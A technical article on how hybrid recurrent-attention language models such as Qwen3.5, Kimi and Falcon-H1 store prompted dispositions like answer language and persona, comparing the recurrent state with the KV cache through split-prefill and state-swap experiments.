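# Where dispositions are stored in hybrid recurrent and attention language models

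## Hybrid models, their two memories, and what it means to store a disposition

A hybrid language model has two mechanisms for carrying information from earlier text to later text. Some of its layers use attention, the mechanism behind the transformer architecture, and keep a separate record of every earlier token (a word or a piece of one). Its other layers are recurrent. They compress all the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, which they update at each new token. Attention is precise but needs more memory and computation as the text gets longer, while recurrence avoids this growth by losing some detail. Developers combine the two so that models can handle long texts with a manageable amount of memory and computation. By late 2026, several of the largest models with downloadable weights had a hybrid design.

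Language models of every design have dispositions, which are behavioural tendencies that hold across many inputs. A model may answer in French whatever the language of the question, keep to the persona of a ship's captain, write curtly, or refuse requests for help with weapons. In a pure transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so there is one memory to search to find out how an instruction in the first line of a conversation still affects the hundredth. A hybrid model has two memories, and they work so differently that what a researcher should monitor or edit depends on where the disposition is stored.

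### How a hybrid model processes a token

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the list has 7,168 entries. The vector then travels up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

The vector hₗ is the input to layer l, and fₗ is the function that layer computes. The running vector h is called the residual stream. The layer's output fₗ(hₗ), before it is added to the residual stream, is called its write site. Measuring the residual stream at layer 20 picks up the contributions of all the layers below, while measuring at the write site isolates the contribution of one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

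Many of the computations in the stack act on each token separately. The attention layers and the recurrent layers move information between tokens.

At each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. *FrontierReplay* (2026), a paper on running hybrid models efficiently, explains that the layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache gains an entry with every token. Because the entries stay separate, a later token can put nearly all its weight on one of them and recover a name or a number from thousands of words back.

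A recurrent layer also computes queries, keys and values, but each of its heads (small units that work in parallel within the layer) keeps a single matrix, the recurrent state, rather than a list. Each new token changes the matrix, and the head reads from it by multiplying it by a query. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, gives the size of this matrix in Kimi K3 as 128 by 128, so each head stores 16,384 numbers regardless of the text's length. A 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys, so in text longer than 128 tokens the keys overlap, and reading one stored value also retrieves parts of others.

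Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, contrast the capacity of the two memories. Attention's memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a recurrent layer's memory is constant. In one of their small-scale tests, a model with a recurrent state of 64 numbers failed at exact retrieval 99.4% of the time, and adding one attention layer reduced the error to zero. They point out that the two models did not have equal memory budgets, since the extra layer brings its own growing cache. The result still shows why developers usually keep some attention even though they could save money by removing it entirely.

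### The update rules

Plain linear attention, the simplest recurrent layer of this family, adds each new key-value pair to the state and never removes anything, so old and new information accumulate in the same matrix and become hard to tell apart. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces how later designs fixed this problem. Two update rules matter most for hybrid models.

Mamba-2, which Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced in 2024, lets the old state fade before it adds the new material:

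Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + Δₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

Sₜ is the recurrent state after token t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the state before it. The forget gate aₜ is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, that sets how much of the old state survives. The remaining term is the write: kₜ is the key, vₜ the value, and Δₜ a positive number for the strength of the write. The product kₜ vₜᵀ is a matrix that files the value under the key. (Dao and Gu write B for the key, x for the value and C for the query, a notation that comes from control theory.)

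Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen models, fades the state too, but it also clears space under the current key before writing there:

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

Here αₜ is the forget gate, I is the identity matrix, and kₜ is a key of length one. The write strength βₜ, which in the standard form is also between 0 and 1, sets both how much of the old content under kₜ the layer erases and how much of the new value it writes. The layer then reads the state with the query qₜ to get oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ.

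A two-by-two state is enough to show how the rule works. Suppose the old state has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 4), so it stores the value (2, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 4) under the key (0, 1). A new token arrives with key (1, 0), value (4, 2), forget gate 0.9 and write strength 0.5.

- Fading multiplies everything by 0.9, so the rows become (1.8, 0) and (0, 3.6).
- Under the key (1, 0) the state now holds (1.8, 0). The new value differs from it by (2.2, 2).
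- Half of that difference, (1.1, 1), goes into the state. The rows are now (2.9, 1) and (0, 3.6).

Gated DeltaNet has moved the entry under the current key partway from its old value towards the new one, and the other entry has only faded. Mamba-2, with the same gate and write strength, would have added (2, 1) to (1.8, 0) and reached (3.8, 1), because it adds to the stored value instead of correcting it.

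Kimi K3 uses a further variant, Kimi Delta Attention. The Kimi Team's *Kimi Linear* report describes it as Gated DeltaNet with a finer-grained gate. Each channel of the state has its own forget gate, instead of one gate for the whole matrix, so one channel can decay quickly while another retains its information. How long information lasts in the state depends on these gates, so they directly affect whether the state could hold a persona through a long conversation.

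### A recurrent layer's output is not its recurrent state

Evidence that a recurrent layer contributes to a behaviour does not show that the recurrent state stores it, as the example above illustrates. Suppose the query is also (1, 0). The layer's reading is then (2.9, 1), of which only (0.9, 0) comes from the old state. The other (2, 1) comes from the current token and would be there even if someone had wiped the state one step earlier.

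Real layers have more routes of this kind. According to SemiAnalysis, a short convolution in a Kimi Delta Attention layer first blends each token's query, key and value with those of its nearest neighbours, and after the layer reads its state, an output gate scales the result before a final linear map mixes the heads. The convolution passes information between adjacent tokens without using the matrix S, and the gate depends on the current token. Mamba-2 also has a direct connection from the layer's input to its output that skips the state.

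Deleting a recurrent layer's output and resetting its state can give different results. If the persona disappears when the output is deleted, the cause may be the loss of the memory carried in the state, or the loss of something the layer computes anew from its weights at each token. Resetting the state while leaving the rest of the layer intact tests only the carried memory.

Each memory also stores information computed by the other kind of layer. In a stack where three recurrent layers precede an attention layer, the attention layer computes its keys and values from a residual stream that already includes those three layers' outputs, so its KV cache contains some of what they computed. Recurrent layers higher up then write what attention retrieved into their states. Finding a disposition in one memory at a given moment therefore does not show which kind of layer produced it.

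### How common the design is

Raschka, who writes technical surveys of model architectures, finds the ratio of recurrent to attention layers more informative than the label "hybrid". The ratio varies, but the largest models tend to have about three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 36 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12 | 3 |
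| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 69 (Gated DeltaNet) | 23 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 | 3.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 | 5 |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 of every 8 (Lightning Attention) | 1 of every 8 | 7 |
| Granite-4.0-H | 9 of every 10 (Mamba-2) | 1 of every 10 | 9 |
| Falcon-H1 | in every layer (Mamba) | in every layer | side by side |

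Raschka gives the figures for Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron models and Ling. The count for Qwen3.8, whose weights Alibaba released in August 2026, comes from *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Alibaba's newest line is still a hybrid. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), the model released in December combines linear attention with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

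Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* place attention at every fourth layer from 4 to 92 and also at layer 93, so the last two layers are both attention. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, very probably has the same layout, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training, which normally changes a model's weights but not the arrangement of its layers.

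The hybrid design is far from universal. SemiAnalysis lists GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3 among the leading open-weight models that use compressed or sparse attention for efficiency. The makers of the strongest closed models do not publish their layer layouts, so outsiders cannot tell how many are hybrids.

Most of these models are sequential, with recurrent and attention layers at different depths. Falcon-H1 is parallel. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes each of its blocks as running attention and a state-space component side by side. A parallel model makes the two mechanisms easier to compare because both read the same residual stream at the same depth. In a sequential model, an apparent difference between attention and recurrence may be partly due to the layers' different depths.

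The ratio of recurrent to attention layers also sets a baseline. If all layers contributed equally to a signal, recurrent layers would supply three quarters of it in a three-to-one model and nine tenths in Granite-4.0-H. A finding that "most of" a disposition comes from recurrent layers therefore means little without dividing each layer type's contribution by its number of layers.

Kimi K3 also uses a scheme named Attention Residuals, in which each layer takes a weighted mixture of the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, with weights that the model learns to set, rather than simply reading a running sum. Wallstreetcn reports that Qwen3.8 keeps the ordinary addition. Methods that assume a single residual stream therefore apply to the Qwen models unchanged but would need some adjustment for K3.

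### Prompted and trained dispositions

The instruction "Answer only in French" at the top of a conversation gives a model a prompted disposition, which lasts only while the instruction is in the context. Fine-tuning the model on thousands of French replies can produce behavior that looks identical, but this is a trained disposition, which is stored in the weights and appears without any instruction.

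Prompted and trained dispositions face different constraints inside the model. When the model writes its reply, a prompted instruction can affect it only through what the layers carried forward from the instruction's tokens. A prompted disposition must therefore pass through the running memory, and it is an open question which of the two memories carries it. A trained disposition, such as replying in French, does not have to, because the weights are available at every token and could produce the French afresh each time. The weights could also write something into the recurrent state at the first token that keeps the rest of the reply in French. An experiment on prompted French is therefore weak evidence about trained French until someone tests both.

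Once the model has written a sentence in French, that sentence becomes part of the context and makes more French likely. A disposition that seems to persist for five hundred tokens may therefore be sustained partly by the model's own words. Measurements on the first few tokens of a reply are less affected by this.

### Three senses of "stored"

Much of the disagreement about where dispositions sit comes from running together three meanings of the word.

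A disposition can be stored in the weights, the parameters that are learned in training and then stay the same for every user and conversation. Researchers can test for this by changing weights or transplanting them. For example, they can swap the weights of some layers between the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning, and see whether the behaviour moves with the weights.

A disposition can also be stored in the running memory that passes from token to token, meaning the KV cache or the recurrent state. Engineers routinely save and reload this memory. *FrontierReplay* deals with a practical problem in doing so. A server can reuse a KV cache up to any page boundary, but it can resume a recurrent layer only from a state saved at exactly the right position. Because the two memories are separable, researchers can also clear one, or pair it with a memory from another conversation,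 as the split-prefill and state-swap tests do.

Finally, a disposition can correspond to a direction in the activations. For example, the residual stream may have a large component along a particular vector when the model is about to refuse and a small one when it is about to comply. Such a direction is not by itself a memory, because the activation at one token is gone when the model moves to the next, unless a layer has written it into a cache or a state, or the weights generate it again.

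All three can be true at once. For example, fine-tuning a model to talk like a ship's captain changes its weights. The changed weights may then write information about the persona into the recurrent state, and the residual stream may have a component along a captain direction at each token. If both happen, the persona can be found in all three places, and each supports a different intervention.

Independently of these senses, Afendulev and colleagues also distinguish what a memory causally drives from what it encodes. The KV cache may well contain the instruction to answer in French, in the sense that the model can report it when asked, while contributing little to the choice of language. Testing only whether the information is present would miss this difference.

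### The tools

Four methods supply most of the evidence, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a single linear function, trained on a model's activations to predict a property such as whether the model is about to refuse. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, typically by replacing its output with zero or its average, to measure how the model's behaviour changes. It can show that a component is needed, but a damaged model may fail for reasons unrelated to the disposition, so careful researchers check that the model still writes fluent text.

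Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might write English in one run and French in another. If copying a single layer's output from the French run into the English run makes the model write French, that output contains enough information to switch the language in that setting.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to strengthen a behaviour, or subtracts to weaken it. The usual recipe is a difference of means:

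s = (1/n) Σᵢ h(pᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ h(rⱼ)

The pᵢ are n inputs on which the model shows the disposition, the rⱼ are m inputs on which it does not, and h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. During generation the researcher replaces h with h + c·s, where c sets the strength. If the behaviour then appears, the direction s can produce it, though the model might ordinarily produce it in some other way.

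In a transformer, researchers usually apply these methods to the residual stream or to the output of a layer. In a hybrid, they can also apply them to the recurrent state, but this is awkward because the state is a matrix for each head rather than a single vector, and any change to it carries forward to later tokens.

### Four views

There are four candidate accounts of where hybrid models store their dispositions. The first is that the recurrent state carries them from token to token, while attention retrieves particular facts. The second is that the attention layers carry them, either by attending to the relevant earlier tokens or through a few heads that specialise in the behaviour. The third is that both kinds of layer write the same direction into the residual stream, so the disposition is not specific to either. The fourth is that a disposition is an attractor, a self-sustaining pattern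 of activity that the model returns to after a small disturbance.

Of the four views, only those about recurrence and attention compete directly, because they disagree about which running memory carries the disposition. The shared-direction view concerns activations and could be true whichever memory carries it. The attractor view concerns behaviour over time. It claims that the pattern recovers after a disturbance, so a recurrent state that only fades slowly would not count as an attractor.

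## The view that the recurrent state carries dispositions

An instruction to answer in German has to affect every word of the reply, but it carries very little information because it only picks one of a few dozen languages. The model may need a phone number from earlier in the same conversation only once, but it needs every digit. On the first of the four views, the model uses attention to look up the number and the recurrent state to keep replying in German.

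Afendulev and colleagues have the strongest evidence for this view. In experiments from September 2026, they let hybrid models read an instruction normally, then removed or swapped one of the two memories before the models answered.

### Splitting the memories

A language model reads its whole prompt before it writes anything, a stage that engineers call prefill. Split-prefill interrupts this stage partway through.

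1. The researchers divide the prompt into a context c, which contains the instruction or the facts, and a query q, which is identical in every condition.
2. The model reads c alone. The researchers save its memory, M(c) = (K(c), R(c)), where K(c) is the KV cache and R(c) is the recurrent state of all the recurrent layers.
3. They build a fresh memory and fill it with both parts, with K(c) alone, or with R(c) alone. A missing KV cache is simply empty, and a missing recurrent state is zero.
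4. Starting from that memory, the model reads q and writes its answer.

Every layer stays active. The attention and recurrent layers process the query as usual and begin to refill their memories from it, so the model lacks only one kind of record of the context. This disrupts the model much less than deleting the layers would.

The model reads the context with all its layers active, so recurrent and attention layers both contribute to each saved memory. Split-prefill can therefore show which memory carries a disposition to the answer, but not which layers produced the disposition.

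Afendulev and colleagues place the cut inside a single user message so the boundary does not look like a change of speaker. For models that reason before answering, they also insert an empty reasoning block. Without it, the models reasoned in English in every condition, which made the answer language impossible to measure.

### A fault that silently discards the state

Split-prefill works only if the model uses the recurrent state that the researchers restore, and common software for running hybrids did not always use it. In many implementations, a recurrent layer used a restored state only if the next input was a single token. If the query arrived as a block of several tokens, the layer started again from zero without raising an error. A researcher would then be testing a model with no context, and could easily conclude that the recurrent state carries nothing.

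Hugging Face's widely used transformers library had this fault. SemanticDiff's *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* reproduces the developers' description of the repair. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next both dropped the saved state on multi-token input. Olmo-Hybrid passed the state matrix on correctly but lost the saved input to its short convolution. The developers took up the problem because it also broke speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. The fix for Qwen3.5 appears in overctrl's *release notes* (2026), dated April 28.

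Afendulev and colleagues check for the fault before they record any result. They run the same query twice, once from the restored state and once from a zero state, and compare the logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token:

Δ = max |logits(q | R(c)) − logits(q | 0)|

If Δ is about zero, the state never reached the output, and they discard the run. On one model they measured a Δ of exactly 0.0000. Feeding in the query one token at a time raised it to 12.1. The other remedy is to change the code so that the layer accepts a starting state along with a block of tokens.

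A large Δ shows that the state has some effect, but not that the software restored it correctly. The Hugging Face developers added a stricter test, which feeds the model the same token alone and as the first of a block, then checks that the outputs match. Before the repair, every element differed. Older experiments that found little in the recurrent state of these models need one of these checks before their negative results provide much evidence.

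### Four tasks

Two of the tasks measure exact recall. In key-value retrieval, the context is a dictionary of 15 to 30 short entries, and the model must return the value for one key. In list indexing, the context is a list of 4 to 10 items, and the model must return the item at a given position. Each task has 200 examples per run, and only an exact match counts as correct.

The other two measure prompted dispositions. For language following, the context contains an instruction to answer only in one of 18 languages, and the query is an ordinary English question. Each run has 450 examples. fastText, an automatic language identifier, identifies the language of each answer. For persona, the context describes one of 15 characters, including a pirate, a samurai, a vampire and a surfer. The model answers 15 neutral questions as each character, which gives 225 examples. A separate language model,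 Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judges whether each answer is in character. The researchers chose it so that no tested model family would judge itself, although it is an earlier model from the company that makes Qwen3.5.

The models always pick their most probable next token and generate at most 8 tokens on the recall tasks and 48 on the others. The four smaller Qwen and Falcon models had three runs each, and the two largest had one. The results for Kimi-Linear, Olmo-Hybrid and Jamba2 have no error ranges.

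On recall, every model scored zero with the recurrent state alone, except that Falcon-H1-34B scored 0.02 on list indexing. With the KV cache alone, Qwen3.5-4B still retrieved 89% of dictionary values and 98% of list items. Most other models had similar results, though Falcon-H1-3B fell to 64% on the dictionary. The recurrent state could not supply the answers by itself, but the recurrent layers may still help attention find them.

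The dispositions mostly went the other way.

| Model | Language, both memories | Language, recurrent state only | Language, KV cache only | Persona, both memories | Persona, recurrent state only | Persona, KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
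| Falcon-H1-3B | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Jamba2-3B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the recurrent state alone preserves about 70% of the model's normal performance on both dispositions, language control and persona. The KV cache alone preserves almost none of the language control and a fifth of the persona. It is hard to explain the language result as the state continuing the style of the earlier text, because the instruction to write German is in English. By the end of the context, the state has to contain something that makes the model write German.

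The last three rows extend the finding beyond the two main families. Olmo-Hybrid uses the same kinds of layer as Qwen3.5. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports tests of several ratios of Gated DeltaNet to attention, including three to one. Kimi-Linear uses the finer-grained Kimi Delta Attention, and Jamba2 uses Mamba layers. All three models follow language and persona instructions better from the recurrent state than from the KV cache. Jamba2 is a noisier case because it follows the language instruction only 63% of the time even with both memories. Oddly, it also retrieves more dictionary values without its recurrent memory of the context (77%) than with it (59%), but only half as many list items.

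On Qwen3.5-4B, Afendulev and colleagues also kept one memory whole and only the lower half of the other's layers. Retrieval survived only with the complete KV cache, and the dispositions survived only with the complete recurrent state. So the states of the upper recurrent layers matter for behaviour. Both conditions discarded upper layers, so this sweep does not show whether discarding only the lower layers would have the same effect.

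### Naming a language without speaking it

After a model is told to answer in German, its KV cache still contains the instruction. Afendulev and colleagues tested what the model can do with it by keeping the instruction as the context and asking the model to name, in one word, the language it was answering in. A model that replies "German" has retrieved the name, while one that replies "Deutsch" has also followed the instruction.

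With both memories, Qwen3.5-9B gave the name in the target language every time. With the KV cache alone, it could report its instruction but rarely obeyed it, giving the English name in 90% of cases and the target-language name in 5%. With the recurrent state alone, it gave the English name in 10% of cases and the target-language name in 95%.

The result also makes it less likely that the KV-only model failed at language following simply because it could no longer find the instruction.

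The test used only 20 languages per run, and the Falcon results are less consistent. Falcon-H1-7B follows the same pattern, with English names in every KV-only answer and target-language names in half of the recurrent-only ones. But in Falcon-H1-3B, the target-language name came more often from the KV cache (40%) than from the recurrent state (10%), even though the recurrent state controlled language well in the larger test. Falcon-H1-34B gave the English name 65% of the time from its recurrent state and 35% from its KV cache. Its recurrent state seems to hold a reportable label too, so the division between knowing and obeying does not always match the division between the two memories.

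### The trouble with deletion, and the state-swap reply

A full KV cache never occurs with a zeroed recurrent state in training, so a behaviour may disappear only because the model is malfunctioning.

The danger is most obvious in experiments that remove whole layers, because the damage can be severe enough that a model would lose its persona along with everything else. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each kind of layer from two small hybrids and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers and to 268,337 without the recurrent ones. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, where they removed only the mixing path from each block, it rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without the recurrent component.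 Removing 18 random layers from the Qwen model was even worse, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the amount of computation removed.

Split-prefill leaves the layers in place, and the high retrieval scores show that the KV-only model can still read a question and find the right answer. But one result suggests that the KV-only condition disturbs longer answers. English is one of the 18 target languages, so if each language has an equal share of the 450 examples, a model that always answered in English would score about 0.06. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.01, so it was apparently not just falling back on ordinary English. Some of its output must have been too short or too strange for fastText to identify as English.

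State-swap avoids missing memories altogether. Suppose context A contains one dictionary and an instruction to answer in French, and context B contains a different dictionary and an instruction to answer in German. The model reads each context separately. The researchers then combine the KV cache from A with the recurrent state from B:

M = (K(c_A), R(c_B))

The model uses this mixed memory to answer a query about the dictionary. Both parts of the memory are now full, and each comes from a normal reading. If attention supplies facts and recurrence controls language, the answer should contain A's value in German, even though the cache still holds the instruction to use French.

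That is what happened in every crossed example on Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, 300 in each direction per model. The other models all took the value from the KV side every time or nearly so, while the share of answers in the recurrent side's language varied:

| Model | Answers in the recurrent side's language, in the two directions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.96, 0.95 |
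| Falcon-H1-3B | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.89, 0.87 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0.72, 0.71 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Jamba2-3B | 0.92, 0.90 |

Jamba2's figures are about as good as they could be, since it got both the value and the language right only 86% to 89% of the time even when both memories came from the same context.

These scores are also higher than those from the recurrent state alone, even though the cache held a competing instruction. Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.00 instead of 0.70, and Falcon-H1-34B about 0.72 instead of 0.41. The two tests are not directly comparable, because state-swap used only six languages and a different kind of question. Still, deletion most likely made the recurrent state look weaker than it is, because a model without its KV cache loses some of its ability to act on an instruction that the recurrent state has kept.

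For language, the state-swap results answer most of the objection, because damage alone would not make a model switch reliably from French to German when only the source of its recurrent state changes.

### The Falcon-H1 exceptions

The persona results for the larger Falcon-H1 models do not fit this view. In Falcon-H1-7B, the KV cache alone gives a persona score of 0.29 and the recurrent state alone gives 0.25. The gap is small, but its 95% confidence interval, from 0.6 to 6.9 percentage points, excludes zero. The gap is wider in Falcon-H1-34B, 0.33 against 0.18, although this comes from a single run.

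With only one memory, neither model comes close to the score it reaches with both (0.75 and 0.80). Even added together, the separate scores fall short. The persona in these models may depend on the memories working together, or each deletion may do enough general damage to hide what the remaining memory holds, and split-prefill cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Language control in the 34B model is also split between the recurrent state and the KV cache. In state-swap, more than a quarter of its answers were not in the recurrent side's language. As the Falcon models grow from 3 to 7 to 34 billion parameters, language following from the recurrent state alone falls from 0.79 to 0.61 to 0.41, and from the KV cache alone it rises from 0.01 to 0.05 to 0.25.

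The leading hybrids are much larger than any of these models, so it matters whether the trend is general, but the evidence is mixed. In Qwen3.5-27B, the KV cache carries more of both dispositions than in the smaller Qwen models, but the recurrent state also carries more. Kimi-Linear has 48 billion parameters and shows one of the cleanest divisions in the table, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

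Falcon's parallel layout may matter more than its size, since the Qwen, Kimi, Olmo and Jamba models are all sequential. *S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) reports that Falcon-H1-7B has attention in all 44 of its layers, while Qwen3.5-4B has 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent ones. Falcon therefore has many more attention layers that could pick up a disposition. A lack of room in the recurrent state is a less likely explanation, since the paper reports a larger total state for Falcon-H1-7B (34.6 million numbers) than for Qwen3.5-4B (12.6 million).

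The type of recurrent layer is harder to rule out, because Falcon uses Mamba-2 and most of the sequential models use variants of the delta rule. Jamba2 offers a partial comparison because it has Mamba layers in a sequential layout. Its persona mainly follows the recurrent state, 0.75 against 0.36. This suggests that the layout is responsible, but one small model with no error ranges is weak evidence. Training otherwise identical parallel and sequential models would be a better test.

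### What the recurrent state seems to hold

Two further tests are based on ideas from psychology. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, dream" often falsely remember seeing "sleep". Afendulev and colleagues gave models lists of 8 to 10 associated words and asked whether a particular word had been in the list.

With both memories, the models never identified an absent word as being in the list. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B identified 98% of the listed words as being in the list, but also 87% of absent words associated with the list and 10% of unrelated words. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 93%, 89% and 1%. The state evidently contains information about the words, even though the model could not recall any dictionary entries from it. It preserves the general meaning of the list better than its exact contents.

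The other test uses compound words. The model reads a list that includes "sunflower" and "moonlight", then has to say whether "sunlight" was in it. With the recurrent state alone, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes in 32% of cases when both parts had appeared in the list, and in 18% or 5% when only one had, depending on which part it was. Falcon-H1-3B showed a similar pattern at lower rates, with 15% for both parts and 6% or 4% for one. The state seems to keep parts of words without a reliable record of which belonged together.

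Recurrent layers could produce such errors because their keys overlap. A query for "sleep" might partly match the keys for "bed" and "dream" and return a strong signal of familiarity. A persona or an answer language could remain largely intact despite this imprecision, since a model can talk like a pirate without retrieving the exact wording of the pirate's description.

Some models made these errors less clearly. From its recurrent state alone, Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of recombined compounds but also 68% of unrelated words, so it was mostly inclined to say yes. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 52% of compounds with both parts present and 50% and 52% with only one, so having both parts had no extra effect. On the associated lists, this larger model accepted only 29% of the absent words, but it also recognised fewer than half of the words that were present.

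If the recurrent state holds general meaning, some of the persona results may have a less interesting explanation. A state that contains "something about pirates" could push the model towards nautical words without carrying the instruction to be a pirate, and the judge might accept those words as evidence of the persona. This is less of a concern for language following, since mentioning German in an English sentence does not normally make a model write in German.

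### What state-swap leaves open

The swap experiments changed the answer language and the dictionary but never the persona. No one has combined the KV cache from a pirate persona with the recurrent state from a wizard persona to see which one the model adopts. Given the split-prefill scores, the Qwen models would probably answer as the wizard. The outcome for Falcon-H1-7B is unclear, and the recurrent view most needs this test in that model's family. None of the four tasks measured refusal, which seems to involve both recurrent and attention layers in Zamba2, another hybrid.

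Some other evidence suggests that a recurrent state can carry a persona. *DREAMSTATE* (Xiao, 2026) found that the states of RWKV-7, a purely recurrent model, cluster by persona. RWKV-7 has no KV cache, so its recurrent state is the only memory that could hold the persona. The finding shows that a fixed-size state is enough to carry a persona, but a hybrid could still rely on attention.

Young's experiments show that the recurrent state can change behaviour in hybrids as well. Young froze all the weights and trained only the state's starting value, which is normally zero, on about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. The share of held-out problems solved rose from 48.8% to 72.2% in Qwen3.5-4B and from 40.5% to 71.8% in Falcon-H1-7B, so the recurrent state has a strong influence in the parallel design too. However, an optimiser found these starting values, and Young measured success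 at programming, so the results do not show that Falcon stores a persona in the recurrent state when a prompt contains one.

The contexts were also short, with a line or two of instruction and sometimes a small dictionary. With a constant forget gate of 0.99, about 37% of an entry would survive 100 tokens, but only 0.004% would survive 1,000. Real gates vary, and a model could renew the signal as it goes along. Young found that, on the measure used, the direct effect of the trained starting state on the model's predictions had fallen to 0.03% by the end of the prompt. Yet in 23 of the 27 problems that changed from failure to success, the answer differed starting with its first character. So a faint trace can still be decisive, at least when training has tuned it for the purpose. Answers of at most 48 tokens cannot establish whether an ordinary instruction lasts through a conversation of 50,000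 tokens.

Some of what looks like storage in the state matrix could start out as a brief carry-over through the short convolution. Afendulev and colleagues treat the convolution's saved input as part of the recurrent memory, and keep or delete it together with the state matrix. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that the convolution in Qwen3.5 is four tokens wide, so at the cut it still has direct access to the last three tokens of the context. If the language instruction comes at the very end, the word "German" may be among them. This would not place the disposition on the attention side. Putting a few neutral sentences between the instruction and the cut would remove the problem.

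Token positions differ between the conditions as well. With a KV cache of length |c|, the query begins at position |c|, but with an empty cache it begins at 0. Afendulev and colleagues did this deliberately, because filling the gap with zero keys would have introduced entries that attention still gives weight to. The difference probably has little effect on Qwen3.5, which according to *ArchSpace* uses rotary position embeddings. These rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and the resulting score depends only on the distance between two tokens:

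(Rₘ q)ᵀ(Rₙ k) = qᵀ Rₙ₋ₘ k

Here Rₘ is the rotation for position m. Moving the whole query to a new starting point doesn't change the distances within it, and with an empty cache there are no other keys to compare. Models whose attention layers have no position encoding, like those examined in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), have no position numbers to shift.

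## The view that attention carries dispositions

In a pure transformer, a persona described at the start of a conversation can influence the hundredth reply only through the KV cache. On the attention view, hybrids work in much the same way. Their few attention layers keep attending to the persona description, or contain a handful of heads that turn it into a way of talking, while the recurrent layers handle more general processing.

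Most of the evidence comes from transformers, where researchers have traced personas and refusals to particular layers and heads. Experiments on two small hybrids also found that attention heads matter most, but for tasks such as naming capital cities rather than for personas.

### Why one vector cannot replace a persona prompt

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book", which combine a persona with a task. For each combination, Xu gave a small instruction-tuned transformer four prompts: one with both the persona and the task (XY), one with only the persona (XB), one with only the task (BY) and one with neither (BB). A neutral phrase, such as "a thoughtful person", filled any gap. Subtracting the residual streams at the same layer and position then gives the separate effects of the persona and the task:

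Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB

Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB

If the two effects add up, h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y should be a good substitute for the real vector h_XY. Xu overwrote the real vector with this sum and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions for the next ten tokens moved. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and is larger the more they differ.

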